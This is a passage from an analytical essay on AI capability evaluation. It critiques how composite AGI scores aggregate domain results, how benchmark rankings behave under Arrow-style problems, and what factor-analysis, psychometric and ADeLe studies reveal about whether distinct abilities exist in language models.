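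### The trouble with zero

A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so a single zero makes the combined score zero, and a harmonic mean would require dividing by zero. Fourati avoids both problems by replacing any zero with a floor, a positive number that he says is too small to affect the results.

The choice of floor does affect the scores. With his floor, equivalent to 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5's geometric mean is about 15. With a floor of 0.000001 it is about 10, and with a floor of 1 it is about 39. All three floors represent "no detectable memory", and no experiment could distinguish the smaller two. Yet choosing between those two changes the result more than most real improvements to the model would.

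The rule can also reward a small improvement more than a large one. If GPT-5 went from remembering nothing to remembering 1% of what it should, its geometric mean would rise from 15% to 39%. If it then went from 1% to 30%, which is the difference between a useless memory and a poor one, the geometric mean would rise only to 54%. The ordinary average would rise from 57% to 60% over both steps together. That may be too small an increase, but most of it would come from the larger improvement.

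The AUC score varies less with the choice of floor. It stays at about 23% with either of the tiny floors, though it rises to about 36% with a floor of 1%. It is steadier because, when a profile contains a zero, M_p is close to zero over almost all of the range below p = 0, so that half of the range adds almost nothing to the area. GPT-5's average height is about 45% over the range from 0 to 1, and extending the range down to −1 roughly halves it. Fourati chose −1 because lower values flatten nearly everything to zero, but for GPT-5 much of that flattening has already happened by −0.25, where M_p is about 0.3%. Most of the drop from 45% to 23% therefore comes from his choice of −1 as the lower limit.

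Penalties of this kind look worse when applied to a human. A profoundly deaf adult might get full marks in nine domains and zero in auditory processing. Their average would be 90%, but their geometric mean, with Fourati's floor, would be 25%, and their AUC score would be about 38%. Any measure of general intelligence that gives such a person 38% is flawed, because the formula penalizes all zeros alike even though only some severely impair a mind.

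The combined score can also depend on how the designer divides the list into domains. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that CHC theory treats memory storage and retrieval as parts of one broad ability. If the two are merged into one domain with 20% of the weight, GPT-5 scores 20% on it and no longer has a zero. The average is still 57%, but the geometric mean rises from 15% to 49%.

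Dividing the list more finely has the opposite effect. When Fourati applies geometric means inside each domain, GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70% to 19% because it scored zero for adaptation, which is only a tenth of that domain. Its auditory processing score falls from 60% to almost nothing. He concludes that even 24% is an upper bound on GPT-5's general competence. A better conclusion is that the method provides no clear point at which to stop dividing the list, since nearly any system (or person) will score zero on something if the list is long enough.

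### Whether other benchmarks confirm the lower score

Fourati offers outside evidence. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and about 10%, both closer to 24% than to 58%. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, GPT-4 scored about 6%, close to its AUC score of 7%.

This is weak support, because the percentage on a benchmark depends on how hard its makers decided to make it. They could have raised every score by adding easy questions. There are also so many benchmarks that someone defending a score of 58%, or 88%, could find one to match. Fourati's own appendix gives results for GPT-5.1, a slightly later model, that range from 1% on one set of contest mathematics problems to 94% on another.

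The comparison is also wrong in substance, because the two scores measure different weaknesses even if they agree. GPT-5's AUC score is low mainly because the model can't store memories, and solving a puzzle on the screen doesn't require long-term memory. A proper check would calculate both the average and the AUC score for many models and test which better predicts their performance on tasks that neither score includes.

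Fourati also applies his measure to 17 benchmarks and four models, and reports that it orders them more clearly than the average does. Gemini 3 Pro comes first with an AUC score of 67%, but it also leads by a wide margin on the average, at 72%. GPT-5.1 beats Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the average, by 58.2% to 56.5%. It loses on the geometric mean, by about 40% to 42%, mostly because it scored 3.5% on a test of understanding computer screens and Claude scored 36.2%. Whether that test should decide between them depends on whether the buyer wants a model to operate a computer, which the formula doesn't take into account.

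### Weights borrowed from people

Reynolds, who works at Humber Polytechnic and the University of Toronto, keeps the average but objects to the equal weights because they treat slowness and the inability to retain anything as equally serious failures. He argues that a slow system can still learn and reason if it has enough time, while a system that retains nothing can never build on its experience.

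Reynolds bases his alternative on an idea from the philosophy of biology, the homeostatic property cluster. Members of a species share many traits, though perhaps no single trait is essential to every member. The species is a real group because mechanisms such as reproduction and common ancestry keep the traits together. Reynolds thinks general intelligence is similarly a set of abilities plus the mechanisms that hold them together under stress. For example, when tiredness weakens a person's working memory, they may concentrate harder or rely more on what they already know. On this view, the abilities that do most to hold the cluster together should get the most weight.

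Measuring that directly would mean damaging one ability at a time and watching the others, which nobody can ethically do to people. Reynolds therefore starts from g-loadings, which measure how strongly each ability goes together with the general factor in human test scores. He mixes them with a judgement about which abilities others depend on:

weight = λ × (share of g-loadings) + (1 − λ) × (share of structural importance)

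with λ between 0.6 and 0.9. He also gives one illustrative set of weights, and it is easy to apply them to GPT-5.

| Domain | GPT-5's score | Reynolds's weight | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 70% | 14% | 9.8 |
| General knowledge | 90% | 13% | 11.7 |
| Mathematics | 100% | 13% | 13.0 |
| Reading and writing | 100% | 12% | 12.0 |
| Working memory | 40% | 12% | 4.8 |
| Visual processing | 40% | 8% | 3.2 |
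| Auditory processing | 60% | 8% | 4.8 |
| Memory storage | 0% | 7% | 0.0 |
| Memory retrieval | 40% | 7% | 2.8 |
| Speed | 30% | 6% | 1.8 |
| Total | | 100% | 63.9 |

Reynolds objects that equal weights are too generous to systems without memory, yet his own weights raise GPT-5's score from 57% to about 64%. He lowers the weight of memory storage from 10% to 7%, so a system that scored zero on storage and perfectly on everything else would now get 93% instead of 90%. He also gives hearing slightly more weight than storage, although he calls storage a central ability and hearing a peripheral one.

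The g-loadings probably explain some of this. They come from differences between people, and almost everybody can remember what happened yesterday. An ability that nearly everyone has may be essential but still do little to predict who will do well on other tests. Reynolds acknowledges that g-loadings show correlation, not cause, and he wants experiments on AI systems to replace them eventually. He presents the weights as a starting point, but they don't yet do what he wants weights to do.

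His advice on reporting is better than his weights. He asks testers to publish the equal-weight total beside the reweighted one, with a range for different values of λ. He regards a gap of less than five points as harmless and one of more than ten as a sign that the weighting matters. GPT-5's gap of about seven points falls between these thresholds.

If each domain can count for anything from 5% to 15%, and the weights add up to 100%, GPT-5's total can range from 43.5% to 70.5%, a spread of 27 points. The highest total comes from putting 15% on each of its five best domains and 5% on each of the others, and the lowest comes from doing the reverse. GPT-4's total ranges from 15.5% to 38.5% under the same limits, so GPT-5 scores higher with any weights within them.

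### Testing whether abilities last

Reynolds's second objection is that the AGI Score measures a model at only one point in time, which no choice of weights can fix. If a model scores 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow, the published score is still 70%. He proposes three indices, each from 0 to 1, that require testing the model again later.

The profile stability index measures whether a system keeps the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Testers run all ten domains, then run them again after a delay, with reworded questions, or with tools removed. They calculate the correlation r between the old and new scores, average it over the different disturbances, and convert it to (1 + r)/2. Since this tracks only the pattern, a system that lost half its marks in every domain would still get a perfect 1. Reynolds therefore adds a separate measure of how much the overall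 level fell. The scale is also odd in that a randomly reshuffled profile, with a correlation of about zero, would have an index of about 0.5.

The durable learning index comes closest to measuring what GPT-5 lacks. Testers teach a system new facts and procedures, check that it has learned them, and test it again after one, three and seven days in fresh sessions without tools. The index is the average share of the original score that the system keeps on the later tests. If the system scored 80% right after the lesson and 40% on every later test, the index would be 0.5.

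The error-decay index measures whether a system improves when told it is wrong. The system gets up to five attempts at a task. If its error rate falls from 80% to 20%, it has removed three quarters of its errors and scores 0.75, minus a penalty if it got worse at some point.

Reynolds combines the three indices with a geometric mean, for much the same reason as Fourati. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 average 0.67 but have a geometric mean of 0.54. He also uses the same tiny floor, so the choice of floor again strongly affects the result when one index is zero. If durable learning were zero and the other two were 0.9, the combined index would be 0.01 with his floor and 0.20 with a floor of 0.01. Publishing the three indices separately would be wiser.

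These retests could also help resolve the argument about notes files and search engines. Reynolds would test a system with its tools working, with the tools damaged (for instance, by corrupting 30% of a database), and with no tools. In his invented example, one system scores 80%, 45% and 20% under these conditions, and another scores 80%, 70% and 65%. He says the tools stand in for a missing ability in the first system and extend a real one in the second. This difference matters to anyone who expects the tools to fail, but the two systems are equally good for a customer whose database works every day.

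All of Reynolds's numbers are illustrations, and he reports no measurements of a real model. But he does make predictions that could prove him wrong. For example, he predicts that if two systems have totals within five points of each other but differ by 0.2 or more in combined stability, the more stable one will do better in actual use within six months. Retesting is the more valuable half of his proposal because it produces new facts about a system, while reweighting only recombines ten existing numbers.

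### Ranking many models

Most composites exist to rank things, and rankings have their own problem. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats a benchmark as an election in which the models are candidates and the tasks are voters. Some benchmarks average the models' scores. Others, such as HELM, a large suite of language model tests, use only the models' order on each task and rank them by how often each one beats another.

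The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings can always satisfy a few modest conditions when there are at least three candidates. One condition is that if every voter prefers A to B, the result should put A above B. Another is that no single voter should dictate the result. A third is that whether A finishes above B should depend only on how the voters rank those two. Counting wins breaks this third condition because adding another candidate can reverse the order of A and B.

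Zhang and Hardt give a nine-task example in which adding a fourth model breaks a tie for first place, even though the new model loses overall to both of the tied models. Four tasks rank the original three models in the order A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. Each task compares three pairs of models, which makes 27 comparisons. A and B win ten each and C wins seven, so A and B tie for first place. The fourth model, D, ranks between B and C on the first seven tasks and last on the other two, and the order of A, B and C stays the same on every task. B beats D on all nine tasks and A beats it on only six, so B now finishes first with 19 wins to A's 16 (the paper prints 17, which doesn't affect the order).

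The AGI Score avoids this problem because it marks each model against a fixed standard, regardless of how other models perform. But averages have a related weakness, because a change that reveals nothing about the models can alter their overall ranking. Suppose testers replace some of the correct answers in one task with random ones. The models should stay in the same order on that task, but their scores will move closer together, so the task will have less influence on the average.

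Zhang and Hardt looked for the most disruptive changes of this sort in seven benchmarks that average scores, and for the most disruptive sets of extra models in eleven that count wins. The more the model rankings differed between a benchmark's tasks, the more its overall ranking could shift. A benchmark that repeats a single task many times is perfectly stable but has no breadth. The shifts they found are worst cases, so everyday rankings will usually be steadier. The result is still awkward for multi-dimensional frameworks, because their designers choose dimensions precisely because they expect the results to differ.

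Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, reply that Arrow's theorem is about methods that must cope with every conceivable set of rankings, and real benchmarks may produce only well-behaved ones. They study majority voting among measures, where one model beats another if it does better on most of them. Extra models can't disturb such a vote, because it compares two models at a time. It can go round in a circle, though. On a test of formal logic, they compared three older models by accuracy, speed and the brevity of their answers:

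| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

If one model beats another by doing better on two of three measures, there may be no overall winner. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of one exam. When they ranked models by average position instead, adding a model could reverse the order of two others in 44 subjects.

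They also prove that circles cannot arise when the rankings have certain structures, such as single-peakedness. Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be put in a line, perhaps from small and fast to large and accurate, so that each measure ranks one place on the line highest and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction. They tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures, and the structure held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of them (41%). At that rate, it is worth checking for the structure before publishing a ranking rather than assuming it holds.

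### Equal weights, or no total

The main argument for equal weights is that the alternatives are worse. Hendrycks and colleagues chose them to reward breadth. Equal weights are also easy to understand, and a designer who sticks to them can't quietly adjust the weights to favour a particular model. Justifying unequal weights would require evidence about how much each ability matters in AI systems, and Reynolds's attempt shows how easily evidence from people can mislead.

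Even with equal weights, a topic's share of the total depends on how the designer divided the list. Hendrycks and colleagues give memory three of their ten domains, and therefore 30% of the total. A designer who counted memory as one of eight equally weighted domains would give it 12.5%. The OECD handbook recommends recalculating a composite with different weights, scales and methods of aggregation, and with some indicators left out, then reporting how much the results change. The OECD follows the handbook's steps for its own composite indexes, and its expert groups advise on the variables and weights. Nobody who publishes a single number for an AI system, or grades AI companies on weighted criteria, has a good excuse for leaving out this test, which takes an afternoon with a spreadsheet.

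Publishing only the profile avoids choosing weights for the domains. A firm that has to make a yes-or-no decision can still set a minimum for each ability the job requires. If it wants recordings transcribed, it can require good hearing and ignore maze-solving. These minimums stop a high score in one ability from offsetting a low score in another where that would be dangerous. The firm also doesn't have to choose a floor or exponent for a combined score, or rely on a theory of general intelligence.

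People like a single number, and if a framework's designers don't supply one, a journalist will calculate it. But a profile of separate domain scores supports some comparisons that are stronger than any based on a total. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten domains and higher in seven, so its combined score is at least as high under every set of weights and every generalized mean. This comparison doesn't require deciding how much mathematics should count relative to memory.

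## Statistical tests of whether the dimensions are real in AI systems

A profile with one score for reasoning and another for memory implies that these are separate abilities in the system. If they are, scores on two reasoning tests should correlate more strongly with each other, across many models, than either does with scores on a memory test. Researchers can check this with factor analysis, the method behind CHC theory.

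### How factor analysis works

Suppose four models take four tests. The scores are invented and tidier than real ones would be. Size is the number of parameters (also called weights).

| Model | Size | Vocabulary | Reading | Algebra | Geometry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 billion | 30 | 35 | 20 | 15 |
| B | 1 billion | 20 | 25 | 30 | 25 |
| C | 100 billion | 80 | 85 | 70 | 65 |
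| D | 100 billion | 70 | 75 | 80 | 75 |

The analyst starts by correlating every pair of tests. Vocabulary and reading correlate at 1.00, because every model scores exactly five points higher on reading. Algebra and geometry also correlate at 1.00. Each language test correlates at 0.92 with each mathematics test.

Next, the analyst supposes that one unobserved variable, the factor f, lies behind all four tests. With scores converted to a common scale, the model for test i is

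scoreᵢ = λᵢ f + eᵢ

where the loading λᵢ is how strongly the test depends on the factor, and eᵢ is whatever is peculiar to that test, including luck. If the tests share nothing except f, the correlation between any two of them equals the product of their loadings. The loadings that come closest here are about 0.974 for every test, which predicts a correlation of 0.95 for every pair. That is slightly too low within each subject and slightly too high between subjects, so the analyst may add a second factor. To decide how many factors to keep, analysts often generate random tables of the same shape and discard any factor no stronger than those in the random data. They then name the factors, which is a matter of judgement.

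Principal component analysis, a closely related method, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation, but it does not include a separate error term for each test. In this table, the first component captures 96% of the variation.

The test scores agree mostly because the large models beat the small ones at everything, so the agreement doesn't establish that these models have general intelligence. If the analyst subtracts the average score for models of the same size, A and C are five points above average on both language tests and five below on both mathematics tests, B and D are the reverse, and the correlation between language and mathematics becomes −1.

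AI models differ from human test-takers in ways that complicate these statistical tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that each model is designed to improve on earlier ones, most train on overlapping internet text, and laboratories optimise for known benchmarks. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adds that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests. Two abilities may therefore rise together across models because of a shared dataset or a bigger budget, even if they have nothing else in common.

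Factor analysis also can't detect an ability that every model has or every model lacks, because it relies entirely on differences between models' scores. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage in the AGI Score. An analysis of only models like these would find no memory factor, even though the deficit is real.

### What the early studies found

Ryan Burnell, later the first author on DeepMind's framework, published an early factor analysis of language models with three colleagues in 2023. Using scores for 29 models on 34 tasks, they found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The three-factor model fit the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where researchers usually want at least 0.90. They attributed the poor fit to the small number of language models. Comprehension, the largest factor, had a correlation of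 0.70 with the logarithm of model size.

David Ilić reported a single general factor the same year. In 2024 he and Gilles Gignac tested the human grouping more directly. They took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, removed redundant ones to leave 591, and assigned the leaderboard's tests to CHC abilities such as reasoning, mathematics, and reading and writing. They could not get an acceptable fit with those groups, but they did with a general factor behind every test and a smaller factor that mixed reading and writing with specialist knowledge. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. They thought the results were better described as achievement, meaning what the models had learned, than as intelligence.

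Also in 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues applied principal component analysis to seven benchmarks and 77 models. The first component captured about 80% of the variation, and the first three captured 97%.

These results are evidence against only the part of the human grouping that the studies tested. A leaderboard of text questions cannot show whether hearing or long-term memory is a separate ability.

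### The general factor since 2025

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each benchmark, of the form

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The index can therefore compare models that never took the same tests, as long as other models link those tests together.

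The Epoch Capabilities Index uses arbitrary units. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that the scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions determine the distances between points, as they do for IQ, so a ten-point gain at the bottom of the scale may not be the same improvement as a ten-point gain at the top. Epoch's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* describes the method as an early attempt.

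Benchmark scores correlate strongly, which supports using one number. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as coding or mathematics, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The gap should be much wider if the categories were largely separate abilities. But Epoch warns that a wide range of release dates raises these figures, just as a wide range of sizes did in the invented table.

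In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first principal component captures about half the variation in benchmark scores. The second is barely distinguishable from noise. Models rank high on the second if they do well at tasks such as operating a computer but badly at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so this component seems to reflect one company's priorities more than a human cognitive ability.

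Epoch offers two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves performance on everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch treats the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's work on coding agents did not also make its models exceptional at mathematics. The distinction matters for forecasting because, in a contingent world, a model that improves at every task its developer worked on may not improve at others.

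Other recent studies also find one large factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. Krakauer's figure was 90%, for 19 models on five benchmarks. It was still 77% after he removed each benchmark's upward trend over time, so the general improvement in newer models is only part of the explanation.

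Krakauer also argues that the general factor is breaking up as developers specialise. Its share falls from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among the newest. But the newest group contains only four models, which he accepts is too few to confirm a second factor. When he adds models one by one to a single pool, the share stays above 90% on the same benchmarks.

After subtracting the general component, he also finds that the remaining correlations average −0.24, which he takes as a sign of underlying specialisation. But the subtraction would produce roughly that average whatever the models were like. The five benchmarks have almost equal weight in the component, so subtracting it leaves five remainders that add up to roughly zero for every model. Five such quantities with equal spread must have an average correlation of about −0.25.

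Krakauer's correlations after removing only the time trend are more informative. All are positive, but they vary in strength. School-level arithmetic problems correlate at 0.90 with short programming tasks, and competition mathematics correlates at 0.86 with PhD-level science, while school arithmetic and PhD-level science correlate at only 0.47. Krakauer calls the two pairs execution and reasoning, but they could simply be easy and hard tasks. Either way, the pairs don't match the subject headings in a framework like the AGI Score, which puts school arithmetic and competition problems together under mathematics.

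The number of factors depends on which models and benchmarks are analysed. The *ADELE technical blog*, by researchers who prefer to rate how much of each ability a task demands, attributes the conflicting counts to changing populations of models and to sets of benchmarks that cover too little.

### Deriving the dimensions from models

Kearns, in a master's thesis at Oxford, suspects that the general factor is largely model size in disguise. He proposes a "structured capabilities model" that includes size explicitly. For a model with n parameters, it has two parts:

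capabilityₖ = wₖ log n + residual

transformed scoreᵢ = Σₖ Lᵢₖ capabilityₖ + errorᵢ

The first line comes from scaling laws, which predict how performance improves as models grow. Each capability k improves with size at its own rate wₖ, and the residual allows a model to be better or worse than expected for its size. The second line is ordinary factor analysis, with loadings L. Apart from constants, the transformed score is log((s − c)/(1 − s)), where s is the proportion of correct answers and c is the proportion that guessing would get right. This transformation accounts for scores flattening out near chance and near 100%.

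His data come from 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles that includes detecting sarcasm, counting objects and working out who is lying. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. After he controlled for size it was 0.48, so size accounts for some of the agreement but leaves a lot. (Parameter count is a rough measure of scale, though, since it ignores how much data a model trained on.)

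Ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores produced one dominant general factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks share. The structured model produced three large factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first covers simple counting, parsing and detecting sentiment. The second covers sarcasm, causal judgement and some logic. The third covers keeping track of things over many steps, an ability found mostly in the largest models. Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion created by scale.

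His own results indicate that transforming the scores, rather than adding information about size, broke up the dominant factor. When he used the transformed scores alone, the three main factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, and adding size changed almost nothing.

The evidence that the structured model is better is also mixed. It does better on two measures that penalise complexity, but a version without size fits the observed correlations more closely. Kearns also hid one task at a time and predicted how the best fifth of AI models would score on it. The average squared error was 1.16 for his model, 1.47 for Ruan's principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from one task, which involves working out when somebody could have gone somewhere.

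More broadly, Kearns proposes building a list of capabilities from model data instead of importing CHC theory. He argues that a theory fitted to people will distort the picture of a model, because people do not have scaling laws and do not memorise test answers from the internet in training. That seems right as a warning, but his data contain no human scores and he did not test the CHC groups. The case against those groups therefore rests on this argument and on Ilić and Gignac's failed fit.

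Bottom-up analysis is also limited, because it can only find factors that the chosen tests measure. Nothing in BIG-Bench Hard requires a model to hear a tune or remember a name until the next day, so no analysis of it could discover hearing or lasting memory. A designer who starts from a theory of human intelligence at least has a reason to consider testing them.

### A claim of total incompatibility

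Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, goes much further than Kearns and claims that CHC theory and language models are fundamentally incompatible. Reddy gave models questions on four CHC abilities and marked each answer twice, once by requiring an exact match with the expected answer and once by asking an AI judge whether it contained the right idea. Across 1,800 evaluations, the correlation between the two marks was only 0.175.

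This finding is about how answers are marked. In one of Reddy's examples, the expected answer is "Paris" and the model replies that Paris is the capital of France in a full sentence. The reply fails the exact match but passes with the judge. A person who answered in a full sentence would fail the exact match too, and nobody would conclude from this that human intelligence is incompatible with CHC theory.

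On the knowledge questions, all eight models scored 100% for exact matches, while the judge gave them between 25% and 62%. The Paris example would produce the opposite pattern, and the abstract describes exact-match accuracy on knowledge as both near zero and perfect. Reddy calculates that eight perfect scores have a probability of about 10⁻¹²⁰, but the calculation treats every answer as a coin toss. A fault in the scoring program is a much more likely explanation for the perfect scores than a new kind of cognition.

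To show incompatibility, a study would need to give the same questions to many people and many models and compare the factor structures. Reddy has no human sample and does no factor analysis, so the design can't support the conclusion, even if it is true.

### Measurement invariance

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, make a more careful case. They define measurement invariance as

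F(X | ξ, group) = F(X | ξ)

where X is the answers to a test, ξ is the hidden trait and F is the distribution of answers. Among test-takers with the same level of the trait, in other words, people and models should give the same spread of answers. Researchers usually check this by fitting a factor model to each group and comparing the loadings.

Human personality questionnaires work badly on language models. They include pairs of opposite statements, such as being talkative and being quiet, and a person who agrees with one tends to disagree with the other. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) measured how far respondents' agreement exceeded what consistent answers would produce. On a five-point scale, the average excess was close to zero for people, 0.6 for GPT-4, and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Sühr and colleagues point out that the models' total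 scores can still look human. A model that strongly agrees with everything scores 5 on one statement and 1 on its opposite, which is scored in reverse. The average is 3, and human averages are also near 3.

Some studies have found evidence that the dimensions are real. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) found stronger signs of a sensible structure in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. *MindShift* (2025) used the MMPI, a long questionnaire that clinicians use to assess personality and mental illness. When prompts gave large models a strong bias towards a trait, the models' scores moved in the expected direction at least 98% of the time, and the paper concludes that the test is valid for models. But a competent actor could do the same without having the trait, so the result shows only that the models can identify what the questions are about.

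*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested whether the questionnaires fail only because they ask about human traits. It used 300 new items about things models do, such as adding disclaimers and refusing harmless requests. Contreras found five factors, which did not match the usual human five but reappeared when he split the data in half. Yet the correlation between models' descriptions of themselves and human ratings of their behaviour averaged only 0.09. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded. This is a problem for bottom-up lists too, because a factor can be repeatable and still fail to describe what a model does.

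Ability tests are less vulnerable to this failure, because agreeing with everything doesn't help with a geometry problem and a correct solution is itself an example of the behaviour being tested. But an item can still be easy for people and hard for models. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) compared 18 models with human test-takers and found none reliable enough to replace them in trials of new questions. According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), questions can rank in much the same order of difficulty for models as for people, but the similarity varies widely between subjects and tests.

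Invariance can fail even between languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that 48% of the items in a mathematics test and 32% of those in a broad knowledge test became easier or harder relative to English, after allowing for models' overall ability.

None of these ability studies compares the loadings of a full set of cognitive tests in people and models, so they leave open whether any particular CHC ability is the same thing in both. They do give reason to distrust percentiles. If different questions are hard for people and for models, a designer can move a model from the 60th percentile to the 80th by changing the mix of questions, however carefully the humans were sampled. Neither issue undermines a claim that a model can solve a certain kind of problem, as long as it has solved enough of them.

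### Looking inside the model

Correlations between models can't be used to tell Epoch's "deep" world from its "contingent" one. Experiments inside a single model are more promising, because the researcher can change one thing while the model's size and training stay fixed.

Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, listed ten abilities, partly inspired by CHC theory, and had an AI model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. They estimated how much each weight in a language model mattered for each set of questions. They then set the most important 1% or so of the weights in certain layers to zero, which should damage one ability at a time, and retested the model on ten well-known benchmarks. Their measure of damage is

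impact = (score before − score after) / (score before − score from guessing)

If a model falls from 75% to 65% on a test where guessing gets 25%, the impact is 0.2.

Most benchmarks depended on several abilities, often not the ones their names suggest. LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, depended more on reasoning about time and everyday causes than on deduction. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, removing Llama 3.1 8B's weights for quantitative reasoning lowered its score from 77.3% to 74.2%, and removing those for recalling details from a passage lowered it to 73.5%. Removing the weights for factual knowledge, however, slightly raised the LogiQA score, perhaps because outside facts distract the model when the answer should follow from the premises.

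Damaging a model's weights provides a kind of evidence that correlation cannot. Arithmetic and recall scores may rise together across a hundred models simply because developers improved both. But if damaging the weights one model uses for recall also lowers its arithmetic score, that model was using at least some of those weights for arithmetic.

These results don't show that the ten abilities are the right ones. Kim and colleagues chose them in advance, and the method would produce an impact score for any ten sets of questions, such as sets about ten different novelists. Drops of three or four points are also small enough to need comparison with the effect of deleting random weights, and it would help to know how much the ten sets of weights overlap. The experiments covered only three models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

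### Useful without being separate

A defender of the frameworks can accept most of this and still keep the list of dimensions. Children's heights and weights rise together as they grow, so a factor analysis of children aged two to sixteen would find one big factor, but doctors record both because a child who is the wrong weight for their height may be ill. Similarly, one general factor accounts for 75% of the variation across 156 models, but two of those models can still differ in ways that matter to someone choosing between them, especially if both are near the top.

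Haznitrama and colleagues provide some support for this reply. They adapted three psychological tests designed for people, and models' average scores on them had a correlation of 0.86 with their average scores on standard benchmarks. By the logic of factor analysis, the new tests added little. But in a game that involves searching boxes for hidden tokens, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 with pictures alone and 0.99 with pictures and a text description. People were more likely to make mistakes because they forgot which boxes they had opened, while models struggled to use a full record of their moves. A developer could act on these results without knowing whether spatial working memory is a separate factor in language models.

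If the ten dimensions are labels for groups of tasks, as the defence holds, high scores on all ten are not ten independent pieces of evidence, because one improvement in training may have raised them all.

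## Tests of whether a profile predicts performance on new tasks

People have more reason to trust a profile if it can predict how a model will perform on tasks the model hasn't been given yet. An insurer that wants a model to check claims cares more about which claims the model will get wrong than about whether reasoning and memory are separate factors.

The most thorough attempt at such forecasts is ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They fix a list of abilities in advance, whereas factor analysis looks for abilities in the scores of many models. They rate how much of each ability a question requires, which they call its demand level, and then place each model's abilities on the same scales.

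### Rating the questions

ADeLe has 18 rubrics. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension, modelling other minds and knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. Five cover knowledge, and two cover features that make a question harder without requiring more of any ability. Each rubric runs from level 0, for a question that needs none of the ability, to level 5+, and includes three example tasks per level. For most kinds of knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education.

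Zhou and colleagues wanted a given level to mean the same thing on every scale. Their rule of thumb is that about one person in 10^(l−1) can answer a question at level l, so one in ten can answer at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 4. One of their examples breaks this rule. Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. They suggest this question may be level 4 for modelling other minds, but most schoolchildren get it right.

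They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, including law school admission tests, olympiad mathematics, chemistry problems and puzzles about dates. This required 289,944 ratings. People took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one rubric, so one person would have needed roughly 3,000 to 6,000 hours to do all of them.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 50 questions for each rubric, with three people rating each question, and then met to settle their larger disagreements. They measured agreement with an index that compares the spread of the ratings with the spread that random ratings would produce. A value of 1 means identical ratings, and researchers usually regard anything above 0.7 as good. Agreement among the human raters averaged 0.83 before the meeting, and agreement between GPT-4o and the settled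 ratings averaged 0.86. All five raters are authors of the paper, so strangers who had only the rubrics might agree less.

### Difficulty that has nothing to do with ability

Three of ADeLe's ratings are there to catch distortions in benchmarks.

Atypicality is how unlikely a question, or one like it, is to have appeared on the internet or in textbooks and tests. A model may answer a familiar question from memory, and a tester who mistakes this for reasoning will overestimate the model.

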